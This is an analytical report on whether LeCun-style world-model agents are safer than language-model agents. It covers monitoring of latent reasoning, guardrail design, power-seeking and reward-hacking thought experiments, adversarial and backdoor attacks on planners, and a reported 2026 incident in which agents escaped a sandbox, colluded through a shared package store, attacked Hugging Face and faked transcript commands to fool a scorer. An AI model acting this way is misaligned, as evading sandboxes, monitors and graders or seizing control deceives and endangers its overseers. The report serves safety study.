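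Zhang and colleagues concluded that Coconut only imitates reasoning. They also found that it relied on shortcuts, such as favouring answer options that had been right more often in its training examples. The swapping experiment supports a narrower conclusion, because the researchers trained the models to use thoughts on ProntoQA's logic puzzles and then tested them on MMLU's general knowledge questions. The models may have ignored the thoughts because the thoughts were of little use for those questions. On GSM8k, where the training and test problems were of the same kind, the thoughts clearly improved accuracy.

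Another method, CODI, gives the thoughts more guidance. According to *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026), it trains a model to give the right answer and to match, at certain steps, the hidden states of a teacher model that reasons in words.

### Learning by trial and error

Both Coconut and CODI need written solutions to learn from. Reinforcement learning, the method behind today's reasoning models, could avoid this because it needs only a correct final answer to reward. Researchers have mostly tried it with soft tokens, which are less radical than Coconut's thoughts. A soft token is a mixture of ordinary token embeddings, weighted by their probabilities:

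c = Σ p(k) e(k), summed over every token *k*

If a model gives "left" a probability of 0.6 and "right" 0.4, the next input is 0.6 times the vector for "left" plus 0.4 times the vector for "right". *SofT-GRPO* (2025) notes that language models can process such mixtures without further training, but that their reasoning may deteriorate or become repetitive when a mixture is too unfamiliar. *The Illusion of Superposition?* (2026) found that equal mixtures collapsed in models of two sizes, so giving a model several possibilities at once doesn't ensure that it will continue to represent them all.

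Reinforcement learning also needs varied attempts so that it can reward the better ones. *Multiplex Thinking* (2026) explains that soft tokens offer no variety because the same context always produces the same mixture. In *Soft Tokens, Hard Truths* (2025), Butt and colleagues solved this by adding random noise to the mixtures. They could then train models on hundreds of continuous tokens, compared with only a few in earlier methods.

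Their best results came from training with soft tokens and then using the model with ordinary ones. *Learning to Reason with Mixture of Tokens* (2025) likewise uses mixtures mainly during training, to help the model explore, and returns to ordinary tokens afterwards. In both projects, continuous reasoning was more useful for training a model than for replacing words.

### JEPAs for language

None of these models is a JEPA in the full sense. Barrault and colleagues say that the LCM resembles one because it predicts representations. They add that a JEPA puts more emphasis on learning the representation, while the LCM predicts in a space that already exists. Coconut's training doesn't compare the thoughts with any target.

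Dinh and Vo (2026), in *The JEPA Paradox in Language*, argue that the usual JEPA loss suits text badly. The surroundings of a hidden patch in a photograph often make its contents clear, but many phrases with different meanings can sensibly fill a gap in a sentence. A predictor that must give a single point ends up between them, as Base-LCM did. In matched experiments on images and text, the text model's training became unstable and its representations collapsed. Dinh and Vo conclude that JEPAs for language must allow for several completions, not that they are impossible. LeCun's 2022 design includes a latent variable for this purpose.

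LLM-JEPA (2025) avoids part of the problem by adding a JEPA loss to ordinary training. The model still learns to predict the next token, but it also learns to align the representations of two versions of the same content, such as a request in English and the code that fulfils it. *Semantic Step Prediction* (2026) notes a drawback: the training data must come in such pairs. *ER-JEPA* (Pu, Fan and Lian, 2026) adds a memory that brings back earlier training pairs, and reports better results than LLM-JEPA on four datasets, including GSM8K.

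*VL-JEPA* (2025) goes further, in a setting where video narrows down the possible answers. As *TrajPred* (2026) describes it, a frozen encoder processes the video, a text encoder turns the right answer into a vector, and a predictor estimates that vector from the video and the question. "The lamp is on" and "the room is lit" can have similar vectors, so the model doesn't have to learn which wording a person chose. It also predicts the whole answer at once and needs to produce words only when someone wants them, which saves time in live video.

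VL-JEPA outperformed comparable token-based models trained on the same amount of data, and responded faster. The VL-JEPA paper doesn't present the model as a general replacement, because token-based models still excel at reasoning, using tools and acting as agents.

| Design | What it learns to predict | JEPA loss? | Autoregressive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large Concept Model | Vector of the next sentence | Similar, but with a frozen encoder | Yes, one sentence at a time |
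| Coconut | The remaining words of the solution | No | Yes, including the thoughts |
| LLM-JEPA | The next token and a matching representation | Yes, as an addition | Yes |
| VL-JEPA | Vector of the answer | Yes | No |

LeCun's criticism of autoregressive models therefore also applies to most of these designs. An LCM can't revise a bad sentence vector once it has generated it, just as a language model can't revise a token. These models also don't search for the answer that minimises a cost function, which LeCun's agent would do.

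### Can anyone read the reasoning?

A person or a second program can read a model's written reasoning and step in before the model acts. If a coding agent writes "I can't fix this bug, so I'll delete the test that detects it", a monitor can stop it. A Coconut model might reach the same decision in a few vectors of several hundred numbers each, rather than in words. Zhang and colleagues warn that such reasoning can look sound even when it depends on shortcuts.

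Their experiments also suggest that continuous thoughts are hard to control. They altered a model's internal vectors to make it treat harmful requests as safe. In Llama 3 8B, altering the vectors of the written reasoning changed the response half the time, while altering the continuous thoughts changed it 5% of the time. In Qwen 2.5 7B, the rates were 12% and 10%.

Researchers can decode some continuous thoughts. Hao and colleagues passed Coconut's first thought through the layer that normally chooses a token, and often found numbers from the middle of the calculation. Zhu and colleagues could tell which places a thought contained by comparing it with the vector for each place. In both cases, the researchers knew what to look for, whereas a safety monitor would have to recognise plans nobody had anticipated, possibly several mixed together in one vector.

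Training can make continuous thoughts easier to read. *Final Checkpoints Are Not Enough* (2026) gives each thought a label taken from the written step it replaces, and trains the model to produce that label as well as the answer. The model works in the same way afterwards. But the model could still rely on information in the vector that the label leaves out.

LCMs are easier to inspect because SONAR can turn each predicted vector into a sentence. But the decoded sentence may still be misleading when a small change in the vector would greatly alter the sentence's meaning.

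Defenders of continuous reasoning can reply that written reasoning isn't always faithful either. Hao and colleagues cite research showing that a model may write one line of reasoning and use another internally. For example, it might choose an answer because the user seems to prefer it, then write a plausible argument that doesn't mention that preference.

This means written reasoning shouldn't be treated as a complete record, but it is still worth keeping. Zhang and colleagues' swapping experiment shows that the written text strongly influenced the answers, and a monitor can catch some bad plans by reading it. The work on soft tokens suggests that developers may not have to choose between continuous tokens and written reasoning, because Butt and colleagues' best models were trained on continuous tokens but wrote out their reasoning in ordinary words when people used them.

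## Would fixed objectives and guardrails make an agent safe?

LeCun wants to build agents that don't choose bad plans, whereas a monitor that reads a model's reasoning is meant to catch a bad plan after the model has made it. An agent that scores the predicted results of its actions can reject a harmful action before taking it. But his published design leaves several ways around its guardrails, and nobody yet knows how to write some of the objectives it would need.

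### LeCun's argument

LeCun explained his reasoning in a July 2025 interview with Nicholas Thompson of The Atlantic, transcribed in Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI* (2025). He said a prompt gives a language model only a weak objective, because the model's response depends on how its developers trained it. The agent he proposes has an explicit objective and "can do nothing else but accomplish this objective subject to the guardrails". He called this kind of design "safe by construction".

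The argument relies on the agent's ability to predict the results of its actions. Brown University (2026) reported that LeCun, in a lecture there, described world models as crucial for taking safe and meaningful actions.

LeCun also argues that machines won't want power unless someone gives them that drive. In his Harvard slides, he called the fear of a robot takeover a mistaken projection of human nature onto machines. He wrote that even in people, intelligence doesn't go together with a desire to dominate, and that engineers will design the agents' goals.

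His 2022 position paper makes this a little less reassuring. LeCun listed a low cost for influencing the state of the world among the drives that designers might build in. This is meant to give the agent varied experience for improving its world model, so a robot might knock over a stack of blocks to see how they fall. Such a drive is far from a desire to rule anyone, but it rewards the agent for having an effect, and the designers would have to limit it.

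### From intrinsic cost to guardrails

In February 2022, Meta AI treated limits on behaviour as one part of the intrinsic cost. The phrase "safety guardrails" appears only once in the position paper from that June, in a passage about the configurator. By 21 July 2023, in his slides at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, LeCun had separated the guardrails from the task objective, which measures the distance to the goal. He defined guardrails as immutable terms that ensure safety, and applied them to every predicted state in a plan and every level of a hierarchical plan.

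This would fix the weakness of planners that score only the final state. LeCun's wording also became more confident. In 2023, he wrote that guardrail objectives "can make them safe", and in March 2024 he added "by construction".

The 2023 slides applied the same idea to chatbots. The system would search for a representation of an answer with a low total cost, including guardrail terms for factuality, toxicity and style. An autoregressive language model would then turn the representation into words. LeCun wrote that minimising the costs "gives guarantees" and makes fine-tuning on human ratings unnecessary.

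However, the guardrails in this design score the representation before the language model writes anything. SONAR's decoder sometimes garbled numbers and technical phrases, and a similar mistake here could turn a safe representation into a false sentence. The factuality term would also need a way to determine what is true.

LeCun told Thompson that designing objectives and guardrails that rule out dangerous behaviour is "not a solved problem", though he considers it feasible. "Safe by construction" therefore means only that the agent would obey whatever guardrails it has, and researchers would still have to work out which ones to give it.

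### Penalties and constraints

The equations in the position paper treat guardrails as penalties. The cost module multiplies each term by a weight and adds up the results, so an agent will break a guardrail if the rest of the plan is good enough. The phrase "subject to the guardrails" describes something stricter, a constraint that no plan may break.

The number world shows the difference. The state starts at 0, each action adds 0 or 1, and the agent plans two steps ahead with a cost of (s − 2)² for each predicted state. Now suppose that state 1 is hazardous and that every visit adds a penalty *p*. Going through state 1 to state 2 costs 1 + p, while staying at 0 costs 4 + 4 = 8. The other two plans also enter state 1, and they always cost more than going straight through. The agent therefore crosses the hazard whenever

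1 + p < 8, or p < 7

A constraint against entering state 1 removes every plan except staying put, however valuable it would be to reach 2.

| How the agent treats state 1 | Cost of crossing | Cost of staying | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty of 5 | 6 | 8 | Crosses |
| Penalty of 10 | 11 | 8 | Stays |
| Penalty of 10, with its weight halved | 6 | 8 | Crosses |
| Constraint | Forbidden | 8 | Stays |
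| Penalty or constraint, but the detector misses the hazard | 1 | 8 | Crosses |

The penalty needed also depends on how far ahead the agent plans. Over *T* steps, staying at 0 costs 4T and crossing still costs 1 + p, so the agent crosses if p is below 4T − 1. A penalty of 10 stops an agent that plans two steps ahead, but an agent that plans ten steps ahead needs a penalty of more than 39. A penalty chosen by testing short tasks could fail on long ones.

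Uncertainty also weakens penalties. If the penalty is 100 but the agent estimates only a 5% chance that state 1 is hazardous, the expected cost of crossing is 6, and the agent crosses. LeCun's slides also allow planning for the worst case, which would raise the cost to 101. But a robot that always planned this way might never carry hot tea past anyone.

Constraints also have drawbacks. In the number world, the constrained agent can never reach its goal. If a car is already skidding, every available plan may break a limit, and a constraint gives the planner no way to pick the least harmful one. An abrupt limit is also hard for a planner that follows gradients to handle, although one that samples many plans can discard the forbidden ones. Engineers could use constraints for the few worst outcomes and penalties for the rest.

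Neither a fixed objective nor a guardrail works if the detector misses the hazard. A model that predicts only every second state has the same problem, because it goes from state 0 to state 2 and skips the hazard in state 1. In LeCun's hierarchy, a lower level with finer predictions could catch the hazard if its own model and detector work.

### Gaps in the published design

In the position paper, LeCun wrote that neither learning nor outside modification should change the intrinsic cost, since the agent might otherwise drift towards bad behaviour. Yet the configurator can still weaken a guardrail by lowering its weight, as with the robot that walked past the stove. The paper doesn't specify how the configurator learns. If developers trained it simply to reduce the agent's total cost, it would learn to weaken the guardrails, because the gradient for each intrinsic weight is the term itself:

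∂C/∂uᵢ = ICᵢ(s)

Whenever a guardrail term is above zero, lowering its weight lowers the total.

Designers could prevent the configurator from changing the guardrail weights, but the configurator also controls what the perception module looks for. If it sets the module to find cups and ignore everything else, the representation might leave out a child in the doorway, and the guardrail would then not respond to the child even at full weight.

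Locking the weights also has a drawback, because designers who had made a mistake in a guardrail would want to be able to correct it. *Safety Implications of LeCun's path to machine intelligence* (2022), an online analysis of the position paper, argues that people could change the agent's motives only by adjusting the cost through the configurator.

The meaning of a guardrail's inputs can change even if its weights don't. The intrinsic cost takes as input a representation from the learned encoder or world model. Suppose a guardrail adds a cost when the third number in the representation exceeds 0.8, which means that a person is within reach. Further training might move this information to the seventh number without making the predictions worse. The guardrail would still check the third number, so it would no longer detect a person within reach.

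Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, raised this problem in the comments on his critique, *LeCun's “A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2023). One commenter replied that immutability is a matter of degree, and that developers could update the world model slowly, perhaps only between versions, to give the people and safety checks around it time to adjust. That is sensible, but an agent updated this way couldn't learn much about a new home or factory after delivery.

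Some guardrails can work without learned perception, because simple sensors can measure battery charge, motor force and temperature, which are close to LeCun's own examples. But the agent still needs its world model to predict how an action will change those readings, and no simple sensor can measure whether someone is about to get hurt.

Mode-1 leaves the largest safety gap because its policy acts without using the cost module. LeCun's statement that the agent can do nothing but meet its objective therefore holds only for Mode-2. In the number world, a Mode-1 policy that had learned to add 1 before state 1 became hazardous would keep adding 1, however large the penalty.

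In the position paper, the agent can predict the next state during Mode-1, so that it can compare the prediction with what happens and improve its world model. Designers could use the same prediction to block unsafe actions, but one step may not be far enough. A car travelling at 20 metres per second and braking at 8 metres per second squared needs 25 metres to stop, but a prediction a tenth of a second ahead would cover only 2 metres. The check would have to cover at least the stopping distance, which would make Mode-1 slower and therefore less useful.

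### Seeking control without wanting power

Byrnes's main objection would apply even if engineers closed all these gaps. Agents with very different goals may find the same subgoals useful, such as staying switched on, gaining resources and stopping people from changing their goals. Byrnes illustrates this with the computer scientist Stuart Russell's remark that "you can't fetch the coffee when you're dead". AI safety researchers call this tendency toward shared subgoals instrumental convergence.

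He applied the idea to three costs from LeCun's paper:

- **Hunger:** An agent that wants a charged battery has a reason to make sure that people can't refuse to recharge it.
- **Pain:** People might damage the agent or fail to protect it, so it has a reason to gain control over its surroundings.
- **Curiosity:** People might not give it enough new things to explore, so it has a reason to stop needing their permission.

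For example, suppose a robot's cost function assigns 50 to a flat battery, and the robot predicts that the staff will forget to charge it one day in ten. The average cost is 5 a day. If taking the key to the charging room adds a cost of 1 for effort and removes the risk, the robot takes the key, even though no term in its cost function mentions keys or control.

The designers could add a guardrail against taking keys. The robot might then talk a cleaner into leaving the door open, at a cost of 2. A list of forbidden actions protects people only if it covers every route the planner can find, and a more capable planner finds more routes. A general term against gaining control over people would make the list unnecessary, but someone would have to define such control in terms of the agent's representation.

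LeCun's point about the desire to dominate doesn't answer this objection. The robot in the example has no such desire and takes the key because doing so lowers its predicted cost. But to do this, it needs a good model of how people behave, a long planning horizon and plenty of freedom to act. V-JEPA 2-AC, moving a cup around a table, has none of these. The objection concerns the far more capable agents LeCun hopes to build.

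One reply Byrnes considered is to leave out hunger, pain and curiosity. He answered that an agent may need curiosity to learn at all, and that useful goals, such as designing a better solar cell, lead to the same subgoals. The other reply is that people also feel hunger and pain, yet make good colleagues when others treat them well. Byrnes answered that most people also have innate drives towards kindness, friendship and following norms. Someone without those drives may cooperate only as long as they benefit from it.

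A commenter on *Safety Implications of LeCun's path to machine intelligence* suggested that LeCun's agent might not pursue one consistent goal, because the configurator keeps changing the weights. Another replied that the agent still chooses the plan with the lowest expected cost at each moment, which could be enough to make it seek power. For example, if the robot took a key today, changing the weights tomorrow wouldn't make it give the key back.

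### Writing kindness as a cost

An agent might behave better if its cost function also made it care about people. LeCun suggested low costs for being with people, receiving their praise and seeing them happy, and a high cost for seeing them in pain. His paper gives no method for calculating any of these costs.

Byrnes therefore had to guess at one. Engineers could record video from a robot and pay people to score each frame from 1 to 10 on five questions: whether the robot is interacting with people, whether it is in their company, whether it is receiving praise, whether people nearby are joyful, and whether people nearby are in pain. The engineers would combine the scores, counting pain as negative, and train a network to predict the result, then freeze the network and put it in the intrinsic cost.

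The score might reward terrible behaviour. In Byrnes's example, the agent straps people into beds and keeps them on heroin and morphine until they thank it for continuing. The people are joyful, free of pain and full of praise, so the network might give the scene a nearly perfect score. Nothing in the cost function gives a strong reason to expect that an agent wouldn't do this, though Byrnes doesn't say that it necessarily would. Raters could mark such a scene down if they saw it, but someone would first have to think of showing it to them.

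Byrnes identified two places where learning could go wrong. The network that scores kindness has to score situations unlike any that people rated. The critic has to estimate the future cost of plans unlike any the agent has tried. Both are forms of distribution shift, and the agent's search makes them worse by favouring plans that the two networks score incorrectly.

For example, an agent that likes films of happy people might start editing its own films. It might discover that a strange texture scores extremely well, and play a film with that texture over and over. Byrnes points out that this seems harmless until people want to turn the film off.

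An error in the critic can also outweigh a guardrail that works perfectly. Suppose the critic in the number world wrongly adds 10 to the cost of staying at 0, raising it to 18. The agent then crosses the hazard at any penalty below 17. Tian and colleagues have since measured a similar effect in small planners.

Commenters objected that LeCun's cost module would read representations rather than raw video. Byrnes agreed that this might help the kindness score generalise, but thought it could make labelling much harder. For example, if the agent notices that someone is physically comfortable but upset, the raters would need to know which of these facts a given part of the representation describes. Reading representations would also leave the problem with the critic unsolved.

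Another commenter suggested that a model could learn how people feel by predicting video of them. Byrnes replied that such a model would learn to predict frames and that engineers would still need labelled examples to connect its representations to feelings.

A possible remedy is to penalise plans that lead into unfamiliar situations. In 2023, LeCun listed preventing bad plans in uncertain parts of the space as an unsolved problem. Byrnes sees some promise in such a penalty but warns that simple versions would stop the agent from learning or inventing anything new. That limit would be acceptable for a robot that clears tables but would defeat the purpose of an agent built to do scientific research.

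Byrnes thinks a solution probably exists, since people are sometimes kind, although he allows that kindness might depend on growing up in a human body among other people. He also rejects the defense that LeCun's paper is only a sketch. He argues that anyone proposing to engineer a new intelligent species can't put off working out how to make it care about people until the other details are finished. In July 2026 he was still writing about how to build human-like social drives into AI.

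Byrnes's critique shows that the position paper contains no workable method for making an agent kind, and that an obvious way of filling that gap is dangerous. It doesn't show that every cost function would fail, and LeCun might have had a better method in mind than the one Byrnes reconstructed.

### Inspecting plans before the agent acts

LeCun's design has one safety advantage that doesn't depend on perfect objectives. In Mode-2, the agent produces a list of predicted states before it acts. *Safety Implications of LeCun's path to machine intelligence* argues that people could check this list for catastrophic states and stop the plan. In the charging-room example, the plan would include a state in which the robot has the key. An inspector could object to that state even though the robot's cost function doesn't penalize it.

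But the inspector would first have to decode the predictions. Some commenters doubted that separate modules would help much, because the states would still be long lists of numbers learned by a network. Byrnes expected interpretation to be extremely hard in this design and even harder in others. He does see an advantage in knowing which part of the system is the world model and which is the critic, because researchers can then examine or change each one directly.

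This advantage could fade if engineers trained the modules together, because the world model might take over some of the decision-making. The 2022 analysis also concedes that a sufficiently powerful agent could learn to predict and avoid the inspectors' checks.

A Mode-2 plan is harder to read than a language model's written reasoning, but it is more closely tied to behaviour because the agent carries out the first steps of the plan it selected. Ideally, people could also read the plan in words.

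Careful checking would take time and money. The analysis estimates that the cost would grow roughly tenfold for every extra nine of reliability, so going from 99% to 99.99% would cost about 100 times as much. It therefore concludes that safety would depend heavily on the companies using the agents, including how much power they gave the agents and how thoroughly they checked the plans. The architecture wouldn't stop a company in a hurry from skipping the checks.

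### Aircraft, laws and AI police

LeCun compares making AI safe to building safe aircraft. He told Thompson that an AI system is about as likely to do something dangerous to people as the next jetliner is to blow up, because engineers will refine AI over decades as they refined jet engines. 박 quoted him as saying in Seoul in October 2026 that developing AI is safer than building jets if proper safety standards are in place.

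Thompson objected that governments regulate aviation very strictly and AI hardly at all. LeCun replied that AI for medical diagnosis or driving also needs testing and official approval, and that chatbots don't because the risk of major harm from them is small. His answer is fair for medical devices, but it hardly applies to a general-purpose agent that could do many jobs, most of which no regulator had tested it for.

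The aircraft comparison shows that engineers can make a dangerous technology very safe without solving every problem in advance. But the low accident rate comes from a long record of flights and crash investigations, and no such record exists for an agent that hasn't been built yet. Unlike the air flowing over a wing, a planner also searches for plans that score well on its objectives, including plans that exploit mistakes in its guardrails.

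In both sets of slides, LeCun also compared designing objectives to making laws, which people already do for "human and superhuman entities". He presumably meant organisations such as companies. The comparison supports his critics at least as much as it supports him, because companies employ lawyers to find loopholes. Laws also need courts to interpret them and legislators to amend them, but LeCun wants the intrinsic cost to be immutable, so the closest equivalent to an amendment would be a new version of the agent.

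He says the "Good Guys' AI police" will take down malicious users' systems. This is most plausible if each police system has a single job, such as detecting break-ins, because people can test a narrow system more thoroughly than a general one. But these systems would also need reliable guardrails, and would have to act before the damage was done.

LeCun's support for open models makes this more pressing. In 2024, he proposed that open systems should share guardrail objectives for safety. A shared guardrail would get a lot of scrutiny, but a flaw in it would affect every agent that used it. A person with the code can also delete an immutable term, even though training can't change it.

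### Will the mistakes appear early?

LeCun's most important reply is that progress will be gradual. He told Thompson that engineers will build systems at the level of a rat or a cat before they approach human intelligence, so they will have time to learn how to make AI safe. In his slides, he proposes to solve alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend, by trial and error in sandboxes, isolated environments for testing software.

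In July 2026, agents from OpenAI escaped from a sandbox and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. LeCun blamed "leaky and horribly designed" sandboxes and called incidents like this "totally preventable" (Forlini, 2026, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*). He also said the agents did exactly what people had asked them to do.

These agents used language models, so the incident isn't direct evidence about LeCun's architecture. He may well be right that better sandboxes would have prevented it, but his own plan for alignment depends on sandboxes, and one of the world's leading AI companies had failed to build a secure one. The incident also illustrates Byrnes's worry about agents that do exactly what people asked, in ways those people would never have approved.

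Much of the disagreement is about engineering. Designers can fix the guardrail weights, check Mode-1 actions and choose between penalties and constraints. They can use existing robots to measure how often a detector misses a person in a doorway. Ordinary testing should reveal most failures before the robots reach people's homes.

Testing can't yet settle how a much more capable agent would behave. LeCun expects dangerous tendencies to show up while agents are still weak enough to correct. Byrnes thinks the work on motives could take so long that developers learn to build powerful agents before they know how to make them kind. If a cat-level agent knocked over a vase to satisfy its curiosity, engineers could correct that. But they couldn't learn from it whether a later agent would deceive its owners to keep its battery charged, because a cat-level agent can't plan that.

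## What evidence is there that such agents are safer?

A fair test would give an objective-driven agent and a language-model agent the same jobs and the same hazards, then count how often each caused harm. The two agents would have to be about equally capable, since a less capable agent might cause less harm only because it can do less. An adversary should also try to make both of them fail, since an agent that avoids accidents may still be easy to trick. The test would have to be large, because reliably distinguishing a harm rate of 1% from one of 2% takes roughly 2,300 trials with each agent.

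Nobody seems to have published a comparison of these agents' safety with that of other AI systems. FAIR's experiments with V-JEPA 2-AC measured how often a robot arm completed its tasks, not how often it did damage. In their conversation, LeCun and Manyika discuss prediction and planning as the case for world models, but neither mentions a safety experiment with them. The 40% reduction in frontal collisions that LeCun cited was for automatic emergency braking in cars, which uses image-recognition networks.

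Other researchers have tested parts of the claim, some by putting safety filters on learned world models and others by attacking planners. The evidence about language-model agents includes a detailed investigation of a real break-in.

### Safety filters

In *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025) built something close to a working guardrail, a filter designed to stop a robot arm from spilling an open bag of Skittles. It is hard to write a formula for how sweets fall out of a soft bag but easy to recognise a spill in a picture, so the researchers labelled images by hand and trained a classifier, ℓ, that gives a negative number when a representation *z* shows a spill and a positive number otherwise.

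The classifier alone reacts too late, because a spill can become unavoidable before the first sweet leaves the bag. The filter also learns a function V, which looks ahead:

V(z) = min{ℓ(z), max_a V(z′)}

Here z′ is the state that the world model predicts after action *a*. V is negative if every available course of action ends in failure.

Suppose ℓ is a trolley's distance in metres from the edge of a platform. The trolley is rolling towards the edge at 3 metres per second, and at the start of each second it can slow down by 1 metre per second. If it brakes at once from 4 metres away, it stops 1 metre short of the edge, so V is 1. From 2 metres away, it ends up 1 metre past the edge even if it brakes at once, so V is −1 although ℓ is still 2.

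Like LeCun's critic, V scores predicted futures, but it uses the worst moment instead of the sum of costs, so a good result later can't make up for a spill.

Before each movement, the world model predicts the result of the proposed action. If V for the predicted state is above a small threshold, the robot carries out the action. Otherwise, a separate safety policy takes over.

Nakamura and colleagues first tried the filter in a simulated driving task where they could calculate the right answer. They chose 250 starting states from which a perfect controller could avoid an obstacle. The filter, working mainly from images, kept the car safe in 240 of them. A version that received the car's true position did so in 246.

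In a harder simulation, a robot had to lift a green block from between two red ones without knocking either over. The basic policy came from DreamerV3, with a penalty for toppling a red block. The researchers compared their filter with SQRL, a form of safe reinforcement learning that estimates the risk of each action and blocks those above a chosen limit. Each method had 50 attempts:

| Method | Lifted the block safely | Knocked over a red block | Did neither |
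|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty only | 64% | 36% | 0% |
| SQRL, risk limit 0.1 | 68% | 28% | 4% |
| SQRL, risk limit 0.05 | 8% | 22% | 70% |
| Latent safety filter | 80% | 20% | 0% |

The penalty was a poor safeguard, even though the researchers had tried different weights for the terms in the reward. SQRL with the stricter limit avoided some accidents mainly by failing to complete the task, which shows why a safety test must also measure capability. The filter had the best results but still failed in 10 of 50 attempts, compared with 18 for the penalty-only policy. With so few attempts, that difference could be due to chance.

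The test on a real arm used DINO-WM as the world model, trained on 1,300 recordings. The robot moved at random in 1,000 of these, and in 150 it picked up the bag and spilled sweets. The researchers then applied the filter to a policy that had learned a bad way of lifting the bag. Without the filter, the policy spilled sweets in 11 of 15 runs, often most of the bag. With the filter, it spilled sweets in 4 of 15, and three of those spills involved a single Skittle. The improvement is probably real, but the true failure rate with the filter could be from about 8% to 55%.

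The filter didn't hinder a good policy, which spilled one Skittle in 15 runs with or without it. The filter also prevented spills when the researchers changed the colour of the Skittles bag or covered the table with a black cloth. But it failed to prevent spills from the stiffer bags of classic and peanut M&M's. Nakamura and colleagues suggest that the encoder recognised the new bags as similar, while the predictor had learned only how a Skittles bag moves.

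If training worked perfectly, the robot would do its best to avoid failure in its own representation of the world. In practice, the world model, the classifier and V can all be wrong, so the researchers don't claim a formal guarantee of safety. The filter also can't protect against an outcome that the world model can't predict, which is why the training recordings had to include spills. Examples of spilled sweets are easy enough to collect, but this requirement is harder to meet for serious harms, such as a robot injuring a child, because nobody wants to collect examples of them.

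A new hazard normally requires retraining V. *AnySafe* (2025) instead trains the filter on many possible hazards, so that a user can specify one later with a picture. This makes mistakes in a guardrail easier to correct, but it departs from LeCun's idea of a guardrail that nobody can change after training.

*How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025) returned to the Skittles task with a filter designed to correct movements smoothly instead of taking over at the last moment. Its developers found that DINO-WM was too large to check 50 or more candidate actions at once on a GPU with 48 GB of memory. A network that rated actions directly could check thousands in 10 milliseconds because it didn't run the world model. Its ratings therefore depended on what it had learned earlier, as in LeCun's Mode-1.

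These results support using learned world models as safety filters. They don't show that LeCun's kind of agent is safer than other kinds, because the filter works with any controller. Nakamura and colleagues used it with imitation policies and with a person operating the arm by remote control. An engineer could also add it to a robot run by a vision-language-action model.

### Attacks on planners

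An attacker can defeat an unchangeable objective by changing what the agent sees. Suppose a planner's goal image has the representation (3, 1), and altering a few pixels changes that representation to (0, 1). Using the same cost function as before, the planner will now aim for (0, 1) and compute a cost of zero when it gets there.

*Spoofing the Latent State* (2026) describes attacks on LeWorldModel that sent the planner towards the wrong result by changing the images too slightly for a person to notice. The attacks didn't alter the model's parameters, so the usual checks, including prediction error on clean data and success on ordinary tasks, gave normal results. SIGReg, which gives the model's representations a Gaussian distribution, didn't prevent the attacks.

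Training can make an encoder harder to fool. *Toward Adversarially Robust World Models* (2026) tested LeWorldModel on Push-T against an attack that could change each pixel by up to 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. The ordinary model succeeded in 18 of 50 trials. With a hardened encoder, it succeeded in 40 of 50, both with and without the attack. But the protection holds only for changes up to the size used in training. The hardening may also have reduced ordinary performance, since LeWorldModel has usually scored above 80% on Push-T.

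Some attacks were less effective. Another kind altered the image so that the encoder represented a false state, such as the agent having already reached its goal. Under one such attack, DINO-WM still succeeded in 38 of 50 trials on the wall task.

*When the World Lies* (2026) shows how an attacker who supplies the model can also plant a backdoor, a hidden fault that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger. The attacker trains LeWorldModel on a mixture of normal and triggered recordings. When the trigger appears, the encoder outputs a false state, and the predicted costs change in the region where the planner searches for actions. The user runs the planner as usual and has no reason to suspect the model. Under LeCun's plan to share open models and guardrails, users would therefore need a way to check what they download.

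These experiments mostly measured failed tasks, because the simulated agents had no guardrails to break. But a guardrail that uses the same representation could have the same weakness. An attacker might cause the encoder to represent a doorway with a child in it as empty, so the agent would not stop.

World models that generate video are vulnerable too. *National Security and Policy Implications of World Models* (Tran, 2026) describes a February 2026 attack on models that simulate driving. Researchers could make vehicles appear or vanish by altering the spatial data the models relied on, while the video still looked normal. Human evaluators judged the attack successful in up to 55% of 100 videos. Training a driving system on the corrupted videos worsened its planning performance by about 20%.

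Tran thinks failures may be harder to investigate in a JEPA, because it produces no picture to examine. But AMI Labs' partner Nabla argues that such systems have an explicit internal state that can give regulators a clear audit trail. Both could be partly right, because a planner can save every state it predicted, but an investigator still needs a reliable way to translate the numbers in those states into facts about a patient or a road.

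Language models have a similar weakness. A carefully worded prompt, called a jailbreak, can sometimes produce an answer that their training was meant to prevent. 박 reported that LeCun now accepts fine-tuning as a safeguard for language models. LeCun had promised that his own agents would instead be safe by design, but the best defence in these experiments on planners, the hardened encoder, also came from training.

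### The break-in at Hugging Face

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face is much stronger evidence that language-model agents can be dangerous. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reconstructed it from about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents sent one another.

OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises. Each agent had to break into a target program through a specified weakness and retrieve a piece of data called a flag. In an estimated 30% to 40% of the target programs, the specified weakness didn't provide a way in. The instructions told the agents to use only that weakness and warned that they would fail if they used another method.

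OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents, but some with impossible tasks discovered that they could leave messages for one another in a shared store of software packages. About 1,200 agents used this message board, and within hours they had worked out how to produce the flag for any task. They didn't submit the flags, because they believed an automated scorer would read their transcripts and reject answers obtained the wrong way.

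The agents then looked for ways to fool the scorer. They built easier versions of the target programs, and some set up scripts that would run after they had finished and report how the scorer worked. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, mainly to learn more about the scoring. They also found a way to make a transcript show one command while they ran another, and about 7% of the transcripts contained small tests of this trick. OpenAI hadn't switched on the check the agents feared, so the flags they already had would have passed.

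OpenAI's report suggests that task difficulty drove much of this behaviour. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the board were among the hardest 22%.

### Are language-model agents intrinsically unsafe?

The incident shows that these agents were unsafe under unusual conditions. The exercises rewarded hacking, and many were impossible. OpenAI had also deliberately switched off the filters that normally block dangerous cybersecurity work by GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved. METR thinks those filters would probably have stopped many of the actions. The other model, which accounted for about 95% of the agents METR studied, was an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release.

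Agents of the same kind also behaved differently from one another. In a LessWrong discussion of the report, *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning*, one reader pointed to an agent that recognised the attack as malicious and refused to take part. Such refusals seem to have been rare. Of 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack started, more than 90% joined in.

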